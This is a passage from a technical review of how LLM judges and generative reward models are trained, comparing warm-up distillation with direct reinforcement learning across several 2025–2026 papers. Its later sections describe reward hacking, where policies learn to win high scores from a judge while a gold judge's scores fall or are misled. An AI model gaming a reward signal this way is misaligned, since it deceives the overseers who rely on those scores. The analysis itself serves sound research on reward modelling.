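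The proof gets $\delta > \varepsilon$ from filtering. If a fraction $\alpha$ of cases passes the filter for SFT, and the shortcut fails on a fraction $q$ of the cases that don't pass, then

$$\delta - \varepsilon = (1-\alpha)(q - \varepsilon)$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $q = 0.37$, the difference is 0.09. The shortcut would fail on 10 percent of RL cases but only 1 percent of SFT examples, so SFT would hardly discourage it.

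This is a sensible account of what rejection sampling can do, since rejection sampling tends to discard the pairs on which an easy rule fails. It fits RM-R1's own warm-up less well, because that dataset kept the quarter of pairs that Claude got wrong, so the shortcut should fail about as often in the warm-up as in RL. The proof is also irrelevant to whether to use a warm-up, since it assumes that SFT has taken place and shows why it might not be enough.

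### Training curves

The case for a warm-up rests on training stability as well as final accuracy, because a run that is likely to collapse is harder to manage. Chen and colleagues plotted reward and response length during RL for the 14B instruct model. Under direct RL, the judgments grew steadily longer as the model learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end. With a warm-up, the judgments started long, shortened for a while and then lengthened again, and the reward rose smoothly throughout.

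The paper suggests that overfitting may have caused the drop. That would be odd if the curve shows reward on the training pairs, because a model that had memorized them would earn more reward. An unstable update or judgments that hit the length limit seem at least as likely. A lower learning rate might help in either case, and a developer could also keep a copy of the model from before the drop. The plots show one run of each kind, so they can't establish how often direct RL fails this way. The final scores in the 32B ablation show no sign of a collapse.

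*Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) offers some independent support for the stability argument. It describes a generative model that scores how well posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, match a search query. In preliminary experiments with direct RL, the model often failed to follow the prompt's multi-step instructions, so the developers added a warm-up on filtered traces from stronger models. This failure differs from a late drop in reward and is closer to the output-format problems that may have held back SCI-Verifier's base model.

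### What the judgments look like

Chen and colleagues use one question, about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, to illustrate how the warm-up affects the quality of reasoning. Chatbot A lists 11 symptoms without explanation. Chatbot B explains seven and advises seeing a doctor. The 14B judge trained with direct RL used a rubric of relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose A. The warmed-up judge gave accuracy the most weight, 40 percent, and chose B, which matches the label. Its stated criticism of A was that some of the symptoms, including vision loss, are not typical of the disease.

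The second rubric is clearly better for a medical question, and Chen and colleagues credit the warm-up. But the judgment is partly wrong. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and standard lists of its symptoms include vision problems. The judge also accepted B's claim that the disease causes dark patches on the hands and feet, which is not a usual symptom. The verdict would still have earned full reward in RL. One example can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the warm-up can teach a judge to rank accuracy first in its rubric without giving it the knowledge to assess accuracy.

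### Warming up on judgments or on reasoning

The second line of RM-R1 models starts from the DeepSeek-tuned Qwen models, which had RL on the full preference dataset and no example judgments. Comparing the two lines shows how a small warm-up on judging compares with a large one on reasoning in general:

| Size | Starting point | Judging warm-up | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
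| 7B | Instruct | yes | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| 7B | Reasoning | no | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B | Instruct | yes | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| 14B | Reasoning | no | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 32B | Instruct | yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 32B | Reasoning | no | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

Averaged across benchmarks, the instruct line clearly beats the reasoning line at 7B, trails it by 1.8 points at 14B and is about level with it at 32B. Results on individual benchmarks are more consistent, with the reasoning line ahead on RM-Bench and the instruct line ahead on RMB at every size. On RM-Bench, the 32B reasoning model scores 91.8 percent in math and 74.1 percent in code, where the best earlier models had reached 73 and 63. General training in reasoning seems to transfer well to judging whether answers are right, but less well to judging whether they are helpful or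 harmless.

The instruct line's example judgments may not fully explain its results on RMB, because the two lines also differ in their earlier training. The largest gap at 32B is in harmlessness. When the judge had to find the best of several answers, the instruct line scored 68.2 and the reasoning line 61.8, while the difference on the equivalent helpfulness test was only 1.6 points. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), the larger Qwen2.5 instruct models had SFT on reasoning and other data, followed by general RL, mainly for alignment. The DeepSeek-tuned models were trained on 600,000 long reasoning traces and 200,000 other examples, with no RL. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which studied the 7B version, found no documented safety training for DeepSeek's distilled models. A judge with little training in what counts as harmful would do badly on harmlessness whether or not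 it had seen example judgments.

Another problem with the 7B comparison is the base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 7B distilled version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialized for mathematics, while the 14B and 32B versions started from the general Qwen2.5 base models. This difference could account for much of the 11.3-point gap on RMB at 7B, which shrinks to 0.7 at 14B and 3.2 at 32B. The 7B result is therefore weak evidence that small models in particular need a warm-up on judging.

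The RL settings also differed. At 14B and 32B, the reasoning line had a higher learning rate, and at every size it trained by RL on the 8,700 pairs that the instruct line had used for its warm-up. The 14B reasoning model also became more accurate as Chen and colleagues raised its token limit from 512 to 8,192, using the same limit in training and testing. A developer who needs short judgments might therefore see a different ranking of the two lines.

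Chen and colleagues present the instruct line as remarkably data-efficient because it needed only 8,700 examples for distillation, against 800,000 for the DeepSeek-tuned models. The 8,700 examples don't include the data from the extensive SFT and RL that had already turned Qwen's base models into instruct models. They cover only the adaptation of those instruct models, a step for which the DeepSeek-tuned models needed no example judgments.

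On RewardBench, the 32B instruct model scored 90.8 with direct RL and 91.4 with a warm-up before RL, and the 32B reasoning model scored 90.9 with direct RL. The choice of route made almost no difference on that benchmark for a large model that had already had substantial post-training of either kind. On RM-Bench and RMB, the warmed-up instruct model and the reasoning model differ by several points, but neither benchmark has a score for the instruct model with direct RL, so the gaps could come from the warm-up's example judgments or from the models' earlier training.

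## Judges trained by reinforcement learning without a warm-up

With direct RL, RM-R1's 32B instruct model came within 0.6 points of the full recipe on RewardBench. Two other 2025 projects, JudgeLRM from the National University of Singapore and J1 from Meta, used no warm-up. They offer the strongest support for direct RL, although neither team trained a judge with a warm-up for comparison. Three other projects tried both approaches, and direct RL failed in one of them.

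### Starting models and training data

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each for one pass over 100,000 pairs of answers from an earlier project, JudgeLM, in which GPT-4 had scored every answer from 1 to 10. The judge writes its reasoning and then a score for each answer. Training uses GPT-4's scores but not GPT-4's reasoning.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on only 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. About 17,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of user prompts to chatbots, and 5,000 from the MATH dataset. To get a worse answer to a WildChat prompt, they had a language model alter the instruction and then answer the altered version. For a math problem, they used a sampled solution that reached the wrong result. Each pair therefore has a label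 without anyone comparing the answers by hand, even when the prompt has no single right answer.

### What the judges are rewarded for

JudgeLRM's reward is the sum of four parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if correct; −0.5 for scores outside 1 to 10; −1 for severe errors |
| Order of the two scores | 2 if it matches GPT-4's; −1.5 otherwise |
| Closeness to GPT-4's scores | 1 if both are identical; 0.6 if the order is right and the differences add up to 2 or less |
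| Size of the gap | 0.2 if the order is right and the gap is at least as wide as GPT-4's |

Suppose GPT-4 scored the two answers 3 and 8. A judgment of 4 and 8 in the right format earns 3.6 in total, with 1 for format, 2 for order and 0.6 for closeness. A judgment of 8 and 3 earns −0.5. When Chen, Hu and colleagues removed the last two parts, the 7B judge's agreement with human labels fell from 78.3 to 75.8 percent. One likely reason is that graded rewards leave fewer groups of rollouts without a training signal, because rollouts that pick the same winner can still differ in how close their scores are to GPT-4's.

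J1's basic reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. To reduce position bias, the tendency of pairwise judges to change their verdict when the two answers swap places, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair into the same training batch. In one variant, they added a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders.

The consistency reward also makes guessing less rewarding. If the judge must be right twice and the two verdicts are independent, sound reasoning that is right 90 percent of the time gets an average reward of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and guessing gets $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The difference is 0.56, up from 0.4 under the basic reward. A judge that always picks the first answer gets no reward, whereas under the basic reward it would be rewarded half the time.

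The consistency reward brought a moderate gain. On pairs with one correct answer each, it raised the share that the 8B judge got right in both orders from 39.1 to 43.9 percent and cut the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8 to 28.7 percent. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2 to 58.4 percent. The J1 judges in the main results were trained on both orders with the basic reward, not the consistency reward.

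Whitehouse and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for putting its reasoning inside the required tags, but this brought no noticeable improvement. One would expect this if the Llama instruct models already followed the format when RL began.

### Direct RL against supervised training

Chen, Hu and colleagues compared their judges with the same Qwen models after SFT on the JudgeLM data. The table gives the percentage agreement with the test labels. GPT-4 labeled the JudgeLM test set, and people labeled the PandaLM test set.

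| Model | Training | JudgeLM | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None (instruct model) | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| 3B | SFT | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| 3B | Direct RL | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| 7B | None (instruct model) | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| 7B | SFT | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| 7B | Direct RL | 83.7 | 78.3 |

Both SFT and RL used GPT-4's preferences as training labels, and the SFT judges predict those preferences almost as well as the RL judges. On the human labels, the RL judges lead by 7.1 points at 3B and 4.7 at 7B. The 7B RL judge roughly matches the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with the human labels 78.7 percent of the time. On F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, the 7B judge scored 59.8 untrained, 68.0 with SFT and 75.1 with RL, while R1 scored 72.5. The lead over R1 depends on how the two models handle ties. Without the tied pairs, their F1 scores are 83.5 and 83.4.

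JudgeLRM argues against relying on SFT because it helps least where judging requires reasoning. Chen, Hu and colleagues divided the PandaLM questions into five domains, such as office software and entertainment, and estimated the share of questions in each that need reasoning to judge. SFT raised F1 by 15.2 points in office software, where that share was 7 percent, but by only 5.6 in entertainment, where it was 29 percent. With only five domains, however, a trend as strong as the one they report would appear by chance about one time in six. RL's lead over SFT follows the share of reasoning questions more closely. It grows from zero in office software to 4.5 points in entertainment, and the share accounts for 95 percent of the lead's variation between domains.

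Both patterns depend on ratings of how much reasoning each question needs, and these look unreliable. One example question rated as needing little reasoning asks for a solution to $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, with $x = 2$ and $x = 0$ as the two answers. According to the explanation attached to the rating, $x = 2$ is correct, but substituting it gives −20, and the only real solution is $x = 4$.

The SFT baseline also has a disadvantage that has little to do with SFT itself. In the one output the paper prints, the SFT judge gives its scores before its explanation, so the explanation can't influence them. The task was to write study notes on American history. One answer repeated that the country had a "tumultuous" past, and the other listed 14 dated events. The SFT judge gave both a 5, while JudgeLRM-7B reasoned before scoring and gave them a 2 and a 9, respectively. The comparison is therefore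 between RL with reasoning before the verdict and SFT without it. SFT on traces that put the reasoning first might have closed part of the gap, as it did on RMB in RM-R1's experiments.

J1 allows a better comparison because an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs and also reasons before its verdict. EvalPlanner used two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses previously collected outputs to train a model to prefer good ones over bad ones. J1 instead learns from judgments it writes during training. The table includes PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences between chatbot answers with pairs in which only one answer is correct.

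| Size | Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Llama instruct, untrained | 55.5 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| 8B | EvalPlanner | 54.1 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| 8B | J1 | 59.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| 70B | Llama instruct, untrained | 65.8 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| 70B | EvalPlanner | 67.9 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| 70B | J1 | 69.6 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |

Direct RL improves on the untrained model everywhere, by up to 19 points. It also clearly beats EvalPlanner at 8B, but the two are close at 70B. One of J1's ablations gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary by chance. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B judge with a negative reward for wrong verdicts instead of zero. Standard GRPO computes the same advantages under both schemes, so the second run was in effect a repeat of the first. The two runs differed by at most 0.3 points on RewardBench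 and each half of PPE, but by 2.6 on RM-Bench and 2.9 on JudgeBench. Given these differences, J1's 70B lead over EvalPlanner is convincing only on PPE.

J1 also beat models that had learned general reasoning through SFT. A 70B Llama fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 46.0 on JudgeBench, 14 points below J1 and slightly below the instruct model with no further training. These results support RL over SFT or DPO alone. They do not show whether a warm-up before RL would have improved J1, because Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a judge with one. The ICLR 2026 version of *J1* adds a 32B judge built on Qwen, also trained only on synthetic data, that beats OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

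### Ten times less data

Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1 outperforms the rival judges DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM and RM-R1 with ten times less data. That ratio is about right only for DeepSeek-GRM, which used 237,000 examples in RL, almost 11 times J1's 22,000. JudgeLRM used 100,000 (4.5 times as many as J1) and RM-R1 about 72,000 (3.3 times). DeepSeek-GRM is also the only one of the three in J1's results tables. On RM-Bench, RM-R1's 32B reasoning model scored 83.9, while a J1 model more than twice its size scored 82.7.

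Even the comparison with DeepSeek-GRM does not separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model. On PPE, J1-70B scores 69.6 and DeepSeek-GRM-27B scores 62.2, but the 70B Llama model already scores 65.8 before J1's training, which accounts for almost half of the 7.4-point lead. J1-8B, trained on the same 22,000 pairs, scores 59.8, below DeepSeek-GRM. The case for J1 is stronger on RewardBench, where training raised the 8B judge's score from 69.5 to 85.7, almost level with the 86.0 of DeepSeek-GRM, a model more than three times its size.

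J1 also misleadingly says that DeepSeek-GRM was first fine-tuned on 1.27 million examples of "judge data". *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.07 million of those examples were general instruction data and only 186,000 were judgments. J1's own count of 22,000 leaves out the instruction tuning that Llama's developers had already done on its starting models. J1 does show that a few tens of thousands of synthetic pairs are enough to turn a good instruct model into a good judge, but it is unknown how many pairs DeepSeek-GRM would have needed from the same starting model.

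### Taking the warm-up out of a two-stage recipe

DeepSeek-GRM offers a more direct test because Liu, Wang and colleagues trained it both with and without example judgments. They started from the pretrained version of Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The judge writes principles for each question, uses them to critique the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. This lets it rate any number of answers at once, whereas J1's main version compares two.

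The first training stage combined the general instruction data with the 186,000 example judgments. The paper describes the judge's principles as self-generated, but the example judgments came from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, so this stage was partly distillation. Liu, Wang and colleagues used rejection sampling and also dropped items as too easy if DeepSeek-V2.5 judged them correctly in all three attempts. The second stage was GRPO on the 237,000 examples, with a reward of 1 if the judge gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

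The ablation removes the example judgments and keeps the general instruction data. The scores are averages over RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE:

| First stage | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1 | 68.7 | 2.6 |
| General instruction data and example judgments | 68.8 | 69.9 | 1.1 |

Direct RL added 2.6 points, almost as much as the 2.7 from the example judgments. Using both worked best, but whichever method was added second contributed less than half as much as it did alone. The gains from RM-R1's two stages overlapped in the same way on RewardBench.

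Liu, Wang and colleagues' ablation also covers RMB, a benchmark on which RM-R1's direct RL has no score. The instruction-tuned Gemma scored 63.1 before training, 68.0 after direct RL, 67.0 after training on example judgments alone and 69.0 after both. For this model, RL could therefore replace nearly all of what the example judgments taught about helpfulness and harmlessness. RM-R1 uses a different model and data, so the result may not apply to it exactly.

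The differences of about one point depend on how the judgments are decoded. The scores above come from greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes its most probable next token. When Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled one judgment at random instead, the warmed-up judge scored 67.8 before RL and 67.9 after it. The benefit of RL returned when they sampled eight judgments and added up the scores, which gave 69.3 before RL and 70.6 after. RL may therefore have partly taught the judge to write judgments that work well in combination.

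In a later test on video, *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeScore, which rates how well a generated video matches its prompt. DeScore starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and video as input. It combines the generative and conventional designs by writing out its reasoning and then using a small extra layer to produce a numerical reward. The warm-up trains the model and this layer on 22,000 human preferences, using reasoning collected in advance. RL then improves the reasoning while the Bradley-Terry loss continues to train the score. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ties excluded on the last two benchmarks.

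| Training | In-house test | GenAI | VideoGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, then RL | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| RL without the warm-up | 72.0 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Warm-up, then RL without the Bradley-Terry loss | 69.1 | 75.4 | 64.8 |

Skipping the warm-up lowers the judge's score by 1.4 to 2.7 points. The in-house test has only 1,469 pairs, so its 1.4-point drop could be due to chance. The drop on VideoGen-Bench, which has 26,500 pairs, is probably real. Removing the Bradley-Terry loss during RL lowers the score on that benchmark much more, by 12 points.

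This only partly tests the kind of warm-up used for other judges, which trains the model to write traces. DeScore's warm-up trains the scoring layer to read them. The run without this warm-up also kept a supervised loss throughout RL, so the scoring layer could still learn to read traces then. The result does show that an 8B model can learn a fairly strict output format during RL. DeScore must put its reasoning inside tags and list scores for aspects such as camera movement in a machine-readable form, and part of its RL reward depends on doing so.

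### A large model that ignored its instructions

The Xiaohongshu search model, whose developers gave up on direct RL, started from a much larger model than DeScore did. According to *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search*, it began as RedOne, the company's further-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, adapted to its search data.

The prompt asks for three steps. The model first compares the query with the post in general terms and scores its relevance from −1 to 3. It then looks for special rules that cap the score. For example, if a query compares several products and the post covers only one of them in detail, the score can't exceed 1. Finally, it reconsiders both steps and gives an overall score. Each step must end with a boxed score. Under direct RL, the model often failed to follow these steps. The developers don't report evaluation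 scores for that run or say how long it lasted, so the model's final judgments may have been better than its failure to follow the steps suggests.

The reward probably contributed to the failure. It is 1 if the final score matches the human label and 0 otherwise, so a rollout that skips the special rules and still reaches the right score gets the same reward as one that applies them. This reward doesn't push the model toward the three steps if it doesn't already follow them. The developers also needed the intermediate scores, because their version of GRPO uses them to assign credit to individual steps.

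After the warm-up, the model followed the procedure but judged badly. The table gives accuracy over the five possible scores, in percent, on 15,000 randomly sampled query-post pairs:

| Training | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels only | 200,000 | 78.6 |
| Warm-up on traces | 150,000 | 59.4 |
| SFT on more traces | 500,000 | 63.1 |
| Warm-up, then standard GRPO | 150,000 + 50,000 | 80.9 |
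| Warm-up, then GRPO with credit for each step | 150,000 + 50,000 | 81.2 |

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained to imitate them scored almost 20 points lower than one trained only on the labels. RL then added more than 21 points. The warm-up therefore mainly taught the model the procedure, and most of the gain in verdict accuracy came from RL. A few thousand traces, or a reward for completing each step, might have been enough to teach the procedure, but the developers report neither experiment.

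### What separates the successes from the failures

The table brings these cases together with RM-R1's direct RL and SCI-Verifier's failed run from a base model.

| Judge | Starting model | Required output | Result of direct RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | Instruct, 3B and 7B | Reasoning, two scores | Beat SFT; no warm-up tested |
| J1 | Instruct, 8B and 70B | Reasoning, verdict | Beat or matched DPO; no warm-up tested |
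| DeepSeek-GRM | Instruction-tuned, 27B | Principles, critique, scores | 1.2 points below warm-up and RL |
| RM-R1 | Instruct, 32B | Task type, rubric or solution, verdict | 0.6 points below warm-up and RL |
| DeScore | Post-trained, 8B | Reasoning, scores by aspect | 1.4 to 2.7 points below warm-up and RL |
| Xiaohongshu | Instruct, 32B | Three steps with company rules, three scores | Often failed to follow the steps |
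| SCI-Verifier | Base, 4B and 8B | Short reasoning, verdict | Poor |

Model size does not explain why direct RL works in some cases and fails in others, since it worked from a 3B instruct model and failed from a 32B one. On the human labels in JudgeLRM, the smaller judge gained 9.2 points over its untrained version and the larger judge gained 14.3, but their final scores were within a point of each other.

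A better explanation of the results is whether the starting model can already produce the required output. JudgeLRM's prompt opens the reasoning section, so the model only has to continue it, close it and write two numbers. An instruct model can do that from the first rollout, so RL can be used to improve the verdicts. The Xiaohongshu prompt requires a long procedure with unfamiliar rules, and a base model may not reliably follow even a simple procedure.

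Direct RL can still improve a judge when the prompt specifies a complicated format, as it did with RM-R1's 32B model. RM-R1 may have succeeded because its steps, such as solving a math problem before grading the answers, are natural for an instruct model. It may also matter that RM-R1 and DeScore rewarded the format and the Xiaohongshu developers did not. DeepSeek-GRM had no format reward either, but its strong penalty for drifting from the pre-RL model helped preserve the format that the model already had. These explanations are tentative because only one failure from an instruct model has been reported, and without scores.

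Every successful judge in the table started from a model that had already had instruction tuning or other post-training, so none of them shows that RL works on a pretrained base model. DeepSeek-GRM is the closest to an exception because it began with pretrained Gemma, but its run without example judgments still included more than a million instruction examples before RL. Leaving out the instruction data lowered the average score before RL by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for leaving out the judgments. For a developer with a base model, this suggests that ordinary instruction tuning can replace much of a warm-up on judgments. SCI-Verifier's judge, the only one in the table trained without either, performed poorly.

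## What happens when other models are trained on these judges

Leaving out the warm-up lowered RM-R1's score by 0.6 points and DeepSeek-GRM's by 1.2 points on benchmarks, which compare a judge's verdicts with fixed labels. But developers mostly build judges to supply rewards, and a model that trains on those rewards for hundreds of steps may start to write answers unlike any in a benchmark. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested judges in this role in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges with and without distillation, then trained other models on the judges' scores. Distillation barely changed one judge's accuracy on a fixed test, but it had a large effect on the RL results.

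### The set-up

The experiment treats gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores count as correct by definition. The judge scored, from 0 to 9, answers that a pool of existing language models gave to a wide range of user prompts, which produced about 164,000 training examples.

The judges started as post-trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which can either reason first or answer directly. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds:

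- Non-reasoning judges had SFT on the scores alone.
- Distilled judges had SFT on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, followed by GRPO.
- RL-only judges had GRPO without the SFT stage.

The last two provide the comparison missing from the SCI-Verifier ablation, which never gave a reasoning model a warm-up on judgments. In both cases, the RL reward depends on the squared error of the score:

$$r(s,\hat{s}) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has no valid score} \\ 1 - \dfrac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

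Here $s$ is the gold judge's score, $\hat{s}$ is the trained judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the gold judge scores an answer 7, a score of 7 from the trained judge earns 1, a 5 earns 0.95, and a 0 earns 0.40.

The finished judges then supplied rewards for training three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each model, or policy, was trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen. The training judge and gpt-oss-120b both periodically scored the policy's answers to held-out prompts.

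### Agreement with the gold judge

Before any policy training, Liu and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then RL | 85.94 | 89.34 |
| RL only | 85.10 | 85.99 |

The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100. For numerical scores, it compares the squared differences between two judges with those expected from random pairing, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 4B, the distilled judge's squared difference is 14.1 percent of the chance level, compared with 14.9 percent for the RL-only judge. The gap is wider at 8B, with 10.7 percent for the distilled judge and 14.0 percent for the RL-only judge. A developer who saw only the 4B result might reasonably decide that the example judgments weren't worth collecting.

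RL added little to the distilled judges' scoring ability. It mainly reduced malformed outputs, such as traces that repeated themselves or never ended, from 5–10 percent of outputs after distillation to less than 1 percent.

The reward helps explain this. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four give the gold judge's exact score, three miss it by two points, and one is malformed. The exact scores get an advantage of 0.41, the near misses 0.33, and the malformed output −2.64. The update strongly discourages the malformed output but barely distinguishes an exact score from a near miss. If 5 to 10 percent of outputs are malformed and they are spread evenly, between a third and just over half of groups would contain at least one. As malformed outputs become rarer, more groups can be used to improve the judge's scoring accuracy, but the distilled judges were already close to the gold judge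 by then.

### Training on the judges' scores

Policies trained on RL-only judges learned to earn high scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This pattern, typical of reward hacking, also appeared with every non-reasoning judge. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak first, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. With that judge, Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested helped.

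The distilled 4B and 8B judges produced the opposite result. Policies trained with them received high scores from both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. But the high-scoring policies had learned to mislead the judges, so their scores did not reflect real quality.

Scores from gpt-oss-120b still fell for policies trained on the smallest distilled judge (1.7B), though less than for policies trained on a non-reasoning judge of the same size. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without further training produced only limited improvement, so the distilled 4B judge's effect came from its training and not from Qwen3's existing ability to reason.

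### What distillation may have copied

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning during training. Their experiment supports this if the goal is for the judge to keep agreeing with the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, while its own scores are used to train a policy. The experiment is much weaker evidence that distilling the gold judge's reasoning makes a judge better at recognizing good answers.

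The same model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the labels, wrote the example reasoning and evaluated the policies. A judge that copies its reasoning may also copy its weaknesses. A policy that exploits those weaknesses would then score high with both judges, making the distilled judge look successful. An RL-only judge is trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning, so its weaknesses are more likely to differ from gpt-oss-120b's. A policy that exploits weaknesses found only in the RL-only judge would get a low score from gpt-oss-120b.

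Copied weaknesses probably don't explain everything. The Llama policy trained on the distilled 4B judge also scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the grader. GPT-4.1 had no role in training the judge, so at least some of the weaknesses are common to other strong models. The RL-only judges may also have had cruder flaws, which the policies learned to exploit first.

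Human ratings of the policies would help separate these explanations, especially ratings of versions saved before the sudden rise in score. If policies trained on the distilled judges were already giving better answers by step 700, the judges were useful up to that point, and a developer could have stopped training there. Another test would be to distill from one model and evaluate with an unrelated one.

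The design also favors distillation, unlike many real projects, because the target is the teacher's own judgments and imitating the teacher brings the judge closer to them. In the Xiaohongshu experiment, where people supplied the labels, imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces worked far worse than training on the labels alone.

### Longer reasoning from the teacher

Gpt-oss-120b can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the distilled judges described so far learned from its high-effort traces. Liu and colleagues also trained 8B judges on the shorter ones:

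| Teacher's effort | Average trace, in tokens | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

The low-effort judge led to the most severe reward hacking of the three. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, particularly from Qwen2.5, but on average their gold scores were lower than those of policies trained on the high-effort judge. The results therefore depended on how much of the teacher's reasoning the judge had.

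Trace length may not be the only cause. For the two shorter versions, the researchers kept only examples on which gpt-oss-120b reached the same decision as it had at high effort. This left 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge, compared with about 165,000 for the others, and probably removed many hard cases. As before, the high-effort judge may also have inherited more of the teacher's weaknesses because it follows the teacher's full reasoning.

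### Agreement and usefulness as a training signal

Ranking the judges by agreement with gpt-oss-120b gives little idea of what happened to the policies:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Mixed |
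| 8B, RL only | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, RL only | 85.10 | Fell |

The judge with the highest agreement, which read a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt, still failed as a source of rewards. Three judges with agreement of almost exactly 86 led to three different outcomes. A test on existing answers can't reveal a weakness that appears only in answers the policy has not yet produced.

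Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theoretical explanation that applies to reward models in general. They study how RL changes the logit of each output, the raw number from which a model computes the output's probability. In a simplified model where outputs share no features, the logit of output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

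where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. An error in $r(y)$ therefore matters more when the policy is likely to write $y$.

Some reward model errors can even help the policy learn. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 1 percent and a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has a probability of 10 percent and a reward of 0.8, and all other answers get a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.80. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.16 and the best answer's at only 0.018, so the policy first moves toward the mediocre answer and may stay near it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its logit shrinks slightly and the policy moves directly toward the best answer. A standard accuracy test would still penalize the reward model for this error.

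A judge's errors on outputs that a policy almost never produces have little effect at first. Shang and colleagues prove a bound on this effect, but it loosens exponentially with training time. This is consistent with Liu's policies, whose gold scores began rising quickly only after hundreds of steps, although the theory assumes a much simpler model than Liu's.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They measured improvement by the score from another reward model, so their results share a limitation with Liu's. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. An adjusted accuracy measure, which ignores ranking errors when the rejected answers score below the policy's average, usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

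*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports similar evidence from one group of eight reward models. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

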